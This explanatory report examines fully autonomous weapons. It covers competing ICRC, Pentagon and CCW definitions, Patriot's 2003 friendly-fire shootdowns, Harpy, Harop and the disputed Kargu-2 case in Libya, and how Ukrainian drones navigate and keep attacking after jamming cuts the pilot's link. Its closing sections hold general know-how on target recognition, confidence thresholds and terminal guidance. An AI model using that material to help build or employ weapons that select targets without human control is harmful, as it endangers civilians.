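# Fully autonomous weapons in combat: what states have used and how such weapons are overseen

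## What makes a weapon fully autonomous?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without input from its crew, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Phalanx fires at missiles and aircraft, mostly where there are few civilians. More recently, small drones that fly over roads and towns have begun to carry computers that can recognise a truck or a tank. Since 2017 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties.

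By 2026, experts disagreed about whether a fully autonomous weapon had already killed someone. On 25 August António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* thought the warning came late. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at Cal Poly, dated the first such targeting to a Ukrainian test two years earlier that, according to an official, killed Russian soldiers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July, apparently after its software had chosen the final target. Yet in March, Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous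 weapons* had reported that weapons in Ukraine could spot and pursue targets by themselves but that none was "fully autonomous" yet.

The dates explain some of this disagreement, since the Zaporizhzhia strike came four months after the article. Much of the rest is a dispute about the word "fully". Transformer did not count a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was involved anywhere in the kill chain, the sequence that runs from finding a target to hitting it. Almost no weapon could meet that standard, because people always launch the weapon and load the description of what it should attack. Even the Zaporizhzhia drone does not meet it, because people sent it to the petrol station. Those who think fully autonomous weapons have already been used look at only one step in the chain, the choice of the specific target.

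The article also quoted a *New York Times* judgement that long-endurance weapons able to rank and pursue several categories of target on their own had yet to appear. A cheap drone that picks its own target badly would fall far short of that level of sophistication, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under each of the official definitions below.

The term "fully autonomous" is more useful when it describes a single attack in which the machine selected the target and no human confirmed the choice or could stop the attack.

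### Three definitions

The ICRC is the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, the rules that bind parties to an armed conflict. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets" without further human intervention (ICRC, 2026). The definition does not depend on whether the weapon uses artificial intelligence, whether it kills, or what its maker intended, so a crude sensor wired to an explosive charge could qualify.

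The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the ICRC. Directive 3000.09, its January 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, defines one as a weapon "that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also includes a category that the ICRC lacks, the semi-autonomous weapon, which "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The US government (2020) explained that its definitions focus on whether the people who use a weapon can rely on it to select and engage targets.

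The CCW experts settled on the third definition on 4 September 2026, when they adopted their final report by consensus. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report to governments the following week, according to the UN's transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), written in Greek, gives the core of the definition as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention.

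The qualifications matter as much as the core. Before the adoption In den Bosch read the group's understanding of them into the record, and an automatic UN transcript preserves what he said:

- The test is what a system "is capable of" doing. Delegations had proposed wording about the purpose for which a system was designed, or its primary function, and the group did not adopt it.
- A weapon stays inside the definition when humans have fixed only a category of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it.
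- A weapon falls outside when it goes after a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. His example was a particular formation that they had identified.

Governments treated this only as a working text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* called it non-binding, and Turkey said for the record that it regarded the definition as descriptive and open to later change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised a "workable and principled definition", but it addressed the July draft, before the final session changed it. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. In November the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years to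 develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so the wording may well change again.

To meet the CCW text's definition, a weapon must "identify" targets as well as select and engage them, and this extra verb has practical consequences. The group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December, as Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He objects to it because humans always do part of the identifying, for instance when they decide what a hostile radar looks like. If a weapon has to perform all three functions alone, a state could point to a nominal human role in one of them and declare the weapon exempt.

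States have also disagreed about whether a weapon must be lethal to count. The CCW group's mandate covers *lethal* autonomous weapons, and during the last session South Korea wanted "lethal force" in the opening sentence. Panama answered that the word has no basis in the law of war, which also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage. As a compromise, the December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) kept "lethal" in the name but added that a weapon still counts if a particular use only injures people or destroys things. The Pentagon's directive also covers non-lethal force, as the text annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) shows.

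### Selecting, engaging and the loop

All three definitions depend on the word "select", but no authority has settled what it means. "Engage" is easier to define and means applying force to the target. A person activates the weapon by putting it in a state where it can attack without further human input. This doesn't have to happen at launch. For example, a pilot may fly a drone for twenty minutes before switching it to a mode in which it searches for targets and attacks them on its own.

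After it is activated and before it attacks, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored pattern that it treats as a target, such as a radar signal, a heat signature or the outline of a truck. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes a sequence in which sensors produce data, analysis checks the data against set conditions, and the weapon applies force if the conditions are met. The whole sequence happens inside an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement.

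People nearly always choose the category of target, and the weapon finds a member of it. Sari describes two ways to define "selecting" a target. If it includes choosing the category, no weapon selects entirely by itself, because a human made that choice. If it means only finding the particular object, the weapon does select by itself, but this description leaves out what people contributed. Sari prefers to ask which tasks humans finish before activation and which they leave to the machine.

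The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (an expendable flying weapon that can wait over an area before it dives on a target), shows this split. Its makers and users decide that hostile air-defence radars are fair targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. Harpy then finds a particular radar and dives on it. Humans cannot perform this last step in advance. Sari calls it individuation, which means confirming that a particular object is, for example, a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van. This is the step to examine when judging reported attacks, so from here on "selecting a target" means choosing the particular object.

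Military writers often sort weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody approves the attack or watches to stop it. These are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India points out, and the real degree of control depends on whether an operator can intervene before the weapon strikes, which an enemy may prevent by jamming the radio link.

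A weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous. A Phalanx gun with a sailor ready to halt it is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, because it can operate without his intervention. But the attacks it makes under his supervision are not fully autonomous in the sense given above.

### Five test cases

Applied to five familiar objects, the wording gives these results on a plain reading:

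| | ICRC | US Directive 3000.09 | CCW text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fits the wording, but the ICRC handles it as a special case | Exempt | Doubtful |
| Heat-seeking missile fired at a chosen aircraft | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Drone that steers itself to a target its pilot picked | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if it can do nothing more |
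| Drone sent to a site where it picks the object to hit | Autonomous | Autonomous, with a grey area over "target groups" | Inside, with the same grey area |
| Software that only recommends targets | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Outside |

Landmines are hard to classify. A soldier arms a mine and leaves, and a footstep may set it off weeks later. Nobody chooses the victim, so on the ICRC's wording the mine looks like a very simple autonomous weapon whose target profile is a certain weight. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (ICRC, 2025) sets anti-personnel mines apart as a "specific case" in a footnote. Yet the ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase states used to define anti-personnel mines when they banned them in 1997. The Pentagon explicitly exempts mines from its directive. Under the CCW text, whether a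 mine counts depends on the disputed verb "identify", since it is hard to argue that a pressure plate identifies anything.

With a heat-seeking missile, the pilot points the seeker at an aircraft, gets a lock and fires, and the missile follows the heat. It may chase a decoy flare and hit something nobody chose, but that is a miss, as can happen with a rifle bullet. Problems arise when such a weapon flies further and for longer. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes a debate in which Ireland called the exemption for weapons whose targets a human has chosen a "loophole", because the operator's judgement about the target becomes more out of date the longer the weapon is in the air. Brazil proposed a condition about the moment and circumstances of the attack. When In den Bosch read out the group's understandings, he mentioned no such condition.

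A drone with terminal guidance steers itself over the last part of the flight. The Bumblebee, which companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine, works this way. A human selects the target, and the drone can do the rest alone, including the final strike. It isn't fully autonomous under any of the three definitions, because a person chose the target.

But suppose that smoke hides the chosen truck and the software can lock onto the one behind it. The Pentagon could still call the drone semi-autonomous, since its makers *intended* it to attack only the operator's target. In den Bosch reads the CCW definition as applying regardless of intention, so a drone *capable* of choosing the second truck would seem to meet it, even if the drone never does so. This is the sharpest disagreement among the three, and it will matter more as it becomes possible to add the capability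 with just a software update.

The fourth case, the self-targeting drone, is at the centre of the current argument. Its crew chooses a place and perhaps a type of object, and onboard software picks what to hit. All three definitions cover it in principle, but groups of targets are a grey area. If the crew has watched five particular trucks drive into a yard and sends the drone after those five, they have determined a specific group, and the software only selects which one to hit. If they send it after any truck in the yard, they have named a category. The two attacks look identical from outside. Bangladesh therefore asked for "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have determined each member. Spain wanted the chair's word order, which prevailed and is close to the Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups".

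Decision-support systems, which only recommend targets, fall outside all three definitions because they apply no force. One example is Israel's Lavender, which reportedly marked people as suspected militants for officers to approve. Such a system remains outside the definitions even if an officer approves each suggestion in a few seconds. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that this software may significantly increase civilian deaths while humans remain formally in charge, and that rules covering only autonomous weapons would overlook it.

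### What a weapon can do and what it did

These definitions describe what a weapon "can" do or "is capable of" doing, so they classify equipment and do not settle what happened in a given attack. Users of Israel's SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition, decide whether it may go after secondary targets, so two identical bombs dropped on the same day may operate under quite different degrees of human choice. Similarly, a pilot may have controlled a drone until impact even if the drone can hunt for targets on its own.

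News reports often conflate three claims: that a weapon can choose targets, that a crew used it in that mode, and that it killed someone in that mode. Each needs its own evidence. A manufacturer's brochure or a computer from the wreckage supports only the first. To support the second, an investigator needs flight logs, the crew's account, or physical signs that nobody could have been steering. A missing antenna is one such sign, though a drone without one might have flown to fixed coordinates rather than choosing a target. The third also requires evidence linking a particular death to a particular attack. Public information is often insufficient to support the second claim, a difficulty that Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also notes.

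Four questions therefore apply to every reported case:

1. Who chose the object that the weapon attacked? A person who picked a road, a building or a type of vehicle has not yet chosen the object.
2. When did a human make the last decision? For a pilot who marks a truck on his screen the answer may be seconds before impact, and for the soldier who buries a mine it may be months.
3. Could anyone watch the attack and stop it? Video without an abort command is not enough, and neither is an abort command that cannot get through jamming.
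4. What limits did people set on the type of target, the area and the time? The December 2025 draft lists all of these, along with the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. They decide how wrong the weapon can go. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while: it is a lawful target on that trip and full of civilians on the next.

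## Which weapons were choosing their own targets before 2022?

Weapons that shoot down missiles have chosen their own targets for decades because people are too slow to do it. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres every second, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun can hit it only over the last two kilometres or so. That leaves a sailor six or seven seconds to notice the missile, decide what it is and fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the delay from involving a human makes a hit less likely, but that human operators also prevent mistaken shootdowns.

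Phalanx can find, track and fire at a target without its crew. One radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer calculates the object's speed and course and checks whether it is approaching the ship fast enough to be a missile. A second radar then tracks both the object and the gun's bullets so that the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The target profile is only a pattern of movement, so it does not distinguish friend from enemy. The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch the gun to automatic, which they do before there is any particular target. A sailor can still order the gun to hold fire if he realises in the few seconds available that something is wrong.

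### Patriot and the aircraft it shot down in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system, has a harder task because it covers a much larger area of sky, where friendly aircraft also fly. Its radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by how it moves, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Patriot also sends out a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

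Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, he reports that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The army would have accepted a very high risk of error in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

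That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when operators switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for people to work through. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the army was impressed and began to rely on the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution, but by his own account it had no effect.

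According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no assignment to fight aircraft, but the system mistook one friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile and another for an anti-radiation missile, and three airmen died.

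The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading directly at them. Their IFF query got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a relayed connection to its headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.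 (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term does not refer to a machine choosing targets.) The computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered the many types available worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched that profile as it descended to land. The inquiry found that if the battery's crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

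This attack was not fully autonomous, because the crew decided to fire after the computer made its mistake. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their rules. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and almost everything they knew about the object came from the system they were supposed to check.

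The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, came closer to an attack without a human decision. After the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to stay in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), which draws on interviews with the people who built and tested such systems, explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired by itself.

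The interceptor carried its own seeker, which switched on as it neared the point where the ballistic missile should have been. It found the F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White. If Hawley is right, the seeker selected that aircraft in flight, and neither a person nor the battery's computer had chosen it. The Defense Science Board describes the error a little differently, saying that the system had classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and the board acknowledges in its public summary that there is "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

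The F/A-18 case falls short of "fully autonomous" in the sense used here, since an operator could have aborted the missile in flight. An army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer because he hadn't done so, which Hawley considered hindsight. But it is a documented death caused by a weapon that launched automatically, based on a machine's classification, at an aircraft no person had selected. It happened seventeen years before the events in Libya that many newspapers presented as the first of their kind.

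Investigators and researchers have disagreed about whom to blame. A *Washington Post* story of December 2004, preserved in the AI Incident Database, reported that military investigators blamed the F/A-18 loss on mistakes by operators at two batteries and a command centre. *Machine Failing* traces the problem to the way the army bought Patriot's software in the 1980s. The manufacturer finished the design before soldiers had a real chance to try it, so faults found in testing were too expensive to fix. This explanation fits the IFF trouble, which pilots and operators had known about for years, better than it fits the ghost tracks, which were much harder to foresee.

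The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the thirty days it examined, while about 60 Patriot units watched the sky. Those units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so an error that happens once in a million observations would probably happen. Over the same period, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine and probably destroyed them all. The other two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board found that a "largely automatic" protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it recommended more operator control.

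More operator control would not have fully solved the problem. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would. *Machine Failing* partly blames the display, which did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to compare readings and calculate it themselves during the fight. People made every important choice in that attack, and it killed far more people than the two Patriot errors combined.

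After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. Air-defence crews have since become a standard example in research on nominal human control, and *Meaning-less Human Control* describes how their work has shifted from active control to passive supervision.

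### Harpy and Harop

Phalanx and Patriot defend a place against approaching threats, while Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, searches for targets over enemy territory. A crew launches it from the ground towards an area where they expect air-defence radars. It can circle there for up to nine hours, which matters because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid such attacks. When a radar whose signal is in Harpy's library comes on, the munition dives on it.

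Harpy has no mode in which an operator looks at an image and picks the radar, so any radar it hits was selected by the weapon. This can be established without a flight log, which makes Harpy easier to judge than most weapons in this field. The manufacturer has advertised it as "an autonomous weapon for all weather". It has caused relatively little alarm because it looks for radars. As Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who writes on drones, told *The Verge*, a child walking down the street doesn't have a high-powered radar in his backpack. He is right that Harpy wouldn't target the child, but a radar signal doesn't show who is standing next to the radar.

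Harop, Harpy's successor, carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch live video, choose a target, steer the munition onto it and call off the dive if something looks wrong. It can also search for radar signals as Harpy does. Observers on the ground may therefore be unable to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target of a Harop strike.

Azerbaijan has used Harops in combat against Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. During four days of fighting there in April 2016, Armenian officials said a Harop had hit a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven people. In the six-week war of autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a much larger scale, including against air-defence systems, and a presidential adviser publicly praised the Harop. There is good evidence that the Harop was present in the fighting and fairly good evidence that it killed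 people.

Neither side has published records showing which mode the Harop's crews used for each strike, but in some cases it can be worked out from the target. A bus emits no radar signal, so the radar-seeking mode could not have found the one hit in 2016, and an operator watching the video probably chose it. The attacks on air-defence radars in 2020 are ambiguous, because the seeker could have found a radar that was transmitting, but an operator could equally have seen the vehicle on screen. Some accounts count every Harop strike in that war as an autonomous attack, which goes beyond the evidence.

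### Libya and the Kargu-2

The case that made autonomous weapons front-page news comes from one paragraph in a 548-page UN report. In the spring of 2020, Libya's internationally recognised government, the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. Turkey backed the government with weapons and advisers. On 27 March the prime minister announced an offensive, which drove Haftar's forces back from the capital over the following weeks.

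In March 2021, a panel of independent experts concerned mainly with breaches of the UN arms embargo described the retreat in a report. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints the relevant paragraphs. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

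This wording doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anything autonomously. The "or" leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted aircraft made all the attacks. "Remotely engaged" sounds more like a pilot at a distance than a machine acting alone. The sentence about programming describes how someone had set the weapons up, and a drone that doesn't *require* a connection to its operator may still have one. The experts called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon in this passage and a loitering munition in their table of arms transfers, but neither term indicates which mode it was flown in.

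Several things that an investigator would want are missing from the passage:

- It gives no date or place for any particular Kargu-2 attack. In its list of embargo violations, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) records the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, and names Turkey as responsible for the transfer.
- It doesn't name the unit that launched the drones, or whether the operators were Libyan or Turkish.
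- It cites no flight data, software or witness for the claim that the drones attacked without a connection.
- It reports no death or injury from a Kargu-2.

The last gap is easy to miss because the next paragraph contains the phrase "significant casualties". The phrase most naturally refers to vehicles, namely Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. Its sentence begins with "These" and follows a mention of the Pantsirs. It also says that "these" suffered even when used in a passive electro-optical role, which would make no sense for soldiers. James Vincent, whose *Verge* article Rešlová also reprints, took the phrase to refer to Haftar's forces.

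The same list of embargo violations includes a Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020 among the equipment that had reached the government's forces. The list names no country as responsible. A Harpy can attack only by choosing a radar itself, so if it was used in the fighting, it would be a simpler case of machine selection than the Kargu-2. However, the list records only transfers and doesn't show that anyone launched it.

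The passage attracted little notice for more than two months. Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling then reported on it, as UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* recounts, and the story spread worldwide in the last days of May 2021. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* raised the possibility of a killing in its headline. A *New York Times* story, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, and KPBS (2021) were more careful and noted that the UN report did not mention any casualties. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* stated without qualification that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons.

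In his first article, Kallenborn wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone. Many retellings dropped the "if". The "AI-based" also matters, because without it the F/A-18 pilot killed in 2003 would have a better claim to be the first known person killed by an autonomous weapon.

Özgür Güleryüz, the chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, denied the story and said that the Kargu-2 needs an operator to press a button before it attacks, according to the EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that such an attack was impossible because the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Neither denial settles much. STM's own publicity had described "machine learning algorithms embedded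 on the platform" that let the drone act against vehicles and people, which is close to the ability that the panel described. Pressing a button could also mean approving one target or just ordering the drone to start searching. Demir was talking about Turkish procedures, which are weak evidence of what happened if Libyans were flying the drones. In the same report, the panel accused Turkey of breaking an arms embargo, which gave Turkish officials a reason to dispute the report whether or not its account of the Kargu-2 was true.

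Specialists who read the passage in June 2021 disagreed about whether the Kargu-2 had been used autonomously, though not about the deaths. Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London told *The Verge* that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were also fired in the battle, so it would be hard to trace any casualty to one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) described a "possible use" and noted that the UN report does not establish that anyone died.

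McDonald's reading is the safer one. Kallenborn is right that the panel's experts seem to have believed that the drones attacked on their own. The experts may have had good sources, but they didn't publish what those sources told them. Later judgements haven't strengthened the case. In August 2021, five months after the panel reported, the ICRC told governments that autonomous weapons were still "highly constrained" in practice, with armed forces using them mostly against certain military objects, in places without civilians and under close supervision. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins dates the first machine targeting of people to the Ukrainian test of 2024, rather than to Libya in 2020, which implies that he doesn't regard the Libyan case as proven.

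### What would prove that a machine chose the target?

As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Neither a video from the ground nor a crater can show which way it was used. Four other kinds of evidence might, but each fails for a different reason.

A flight log is the best evidence of whether a drone chose its own target. A complete log records, with times, the drone's mode, the commands it received, the state of its radio link and what its software detected. If a log showed that the crew switched the drone to autonomous search, that no command arrived after that, and that eleven minutes later the software detected a truck and began a dive, it would establish that the software chose the truck. It would not show who was in the truck. Complete logs are also hard to obtain. The warhead usually destroys the copy on board, and the copy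 at the ground station stops when the link drops, just when the period of interest begins. The army that holds the log may also refuse to release it, or may edit it first.

Software from a drone that failed to explode can show what kinds of object it recognises, how close a match it needs, and whether it waits for a human to confirm before it dives. This evidence is more useful for disproving a claim that a drone attacked on its own than for proving one. If the code has no way to attack without confirmation, a report that this type of drone did so is probably wrong, at least for that version. If the code does allow it, an investigator would also need the settings for that particular flight, which may survive in the drone's memory, to learn whether it happened. Developers can also change the code between flights, so a drone captured in June may not behave like the one that struck in May.

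An investigator may also find that the drone had no working control link. If it had neither a radio receiver nor a cable, nobody was steering it when it hit, but it may still have flown to fixed coordinates or to a target that an operator had locked before contact ended. A moving target helps to rule out fixed coordinates, since a drone that hits a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour must have been following it. If the truck came into range only after the link was lost, no operator could have locked it as the target. Recordings of radio traffic near the strike could show when the link was lost. The UN panel's phrase about data connectivity doesn't establish even that the link was missing, because it concerns what the drones needed and not whether anyone was in contact with them.

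Testimony from the unit can cover what the machines don't record. The crew know whether they picked a target or only an area, what they expected the drone to do and whether they tried to stop it. But soldiers who may have hit civilians have reason to blame the software, and a company selling drones might exaggerate their autonomy to one audience and play it down to another. People who were attacked can describe a drone that circled, passed over one vehicle and dived on the next, but a human pilot can fly that way too. Statements from officials who weren't there, such as Güleryüz and Demir, hardly count as testimony about a particular attack.

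None of this links the drone to a particular death. Making that link requires matching fragments, wounds and times, and in Libya the same columns were also under fire from artillery, rockets and piloted drones.

The Tornado case is well documented. British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and the US Army shared information from its own investigation. They could establish what the Patriot crew saw on their screen and how long the crew had to act. This evidence was available because the two countries were allies and both wanted to know what had happened. In most wars, such evidence is divided between enemies, with the wreckage held by the side that was hit and the logs and crew by the side that attacked.

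## How does a drone find and attack a target without an operator?

Most attack drones in Ukraine still need a pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers over a radio link. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), these drones far outnumber semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. But the link often fails just before impact because armies put jammers around the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and tanks. The jammers transmit noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands.

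*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger stations that disrupt radio over a much wider area. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones. Jamming blocks satellite navigation too, so a drone near the front may lose track of its position as well as lose contact with its pilot. Even without jamming, a hill or a building can cut the signal as the drone descends. Some drones communicate by satellite instead, but their antennas can lose contact in a steep dive, as HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026) explains.

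It is hard to say how many drones jamming brings down. Reports have blamed Russian electronic warfare for 75% of Ukrainian drone losses, but that figure is third-hand, from a UK Parliament briefing cited by Defence24, a Polish defence news site.

One remedy is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it. Another is to let an onboard computer do some of the pilot's work. The second approach also reduces the demand for personnel, which helps Ukraine because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS reports that operators can learn to use drones with autonomous features in a day or less. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. By the end of that year, the *New York Times* was describing daily combat use, and one Ukrainian company had delivered more than 50,000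 guidance modules to front-line units.

### From launch to impact

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts between successive camera images. Small errors add up over a long flight, so the drone's computer also compares these images with satellite pictures of the route, which the crew loaded before launch. When the two match, the computer corrects its estimate of the drone's position. According to CSIS, some of Ukraine's long-range drones navigate this way, along routes that usually have more than a thousand waypoints.

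Near the target, software can search the camera image for objects. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL (*Zebra Trucks*, 2026) that developers train it on a very large number of labelled pictures, from which it learns to associate colours, textures and patterns with labels such as "truck" or "tank". The label is based on an object's appearance, so it doesn't identify who is using the object. One kit that CSIS examined can identify tanks, artillery, infantry, and civilian cars and minivans.

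A detector of this kind scores how well each object fits a label, and the developers or the crew set a confidence threshold below which the software ignores the object. Lowering the threshold helps the software detect army trucks half hidden under trees, but also makes it mistake more farm lorries for army trucks. According to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), such a drone can head for whatever "most closely matches" a stored image. If no tank is in view, the closest match may be a tractor, and only the threshold keeps the drone from attacking it.

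After the pilot or the software has selected an object, the drone has to track it. In one widely used module that CSIS saw demonstrated, one algorithm follows the target's movement, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the drone gets closer. The drone then corrects its course as it dives. Interviewees told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

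### Where the human decision falls

Most commonly, the pilot selects the target and the drone finishes the attack. The *New York Times* followed one such strike in 2025 near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Another pilot had tried twice to hit warehouses that seemed to shelter a Russian drone team, but Russian jammers had stopped both drones. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then made a third attempt, using a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator compared the camera image with a map, both men agreed on a building, and Lipa flipped a switch to let the drone finish the attack. The drone lost its link during the descent but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone.

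People chose that building shortly before impact, but nobody could call off the dive once the link was gone. The time between decision and impact is also growing. One company's guidance worked from 400 metres away in its early versions and from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in about 72, which is long enough for someone to walk out of a house and get into the truck.

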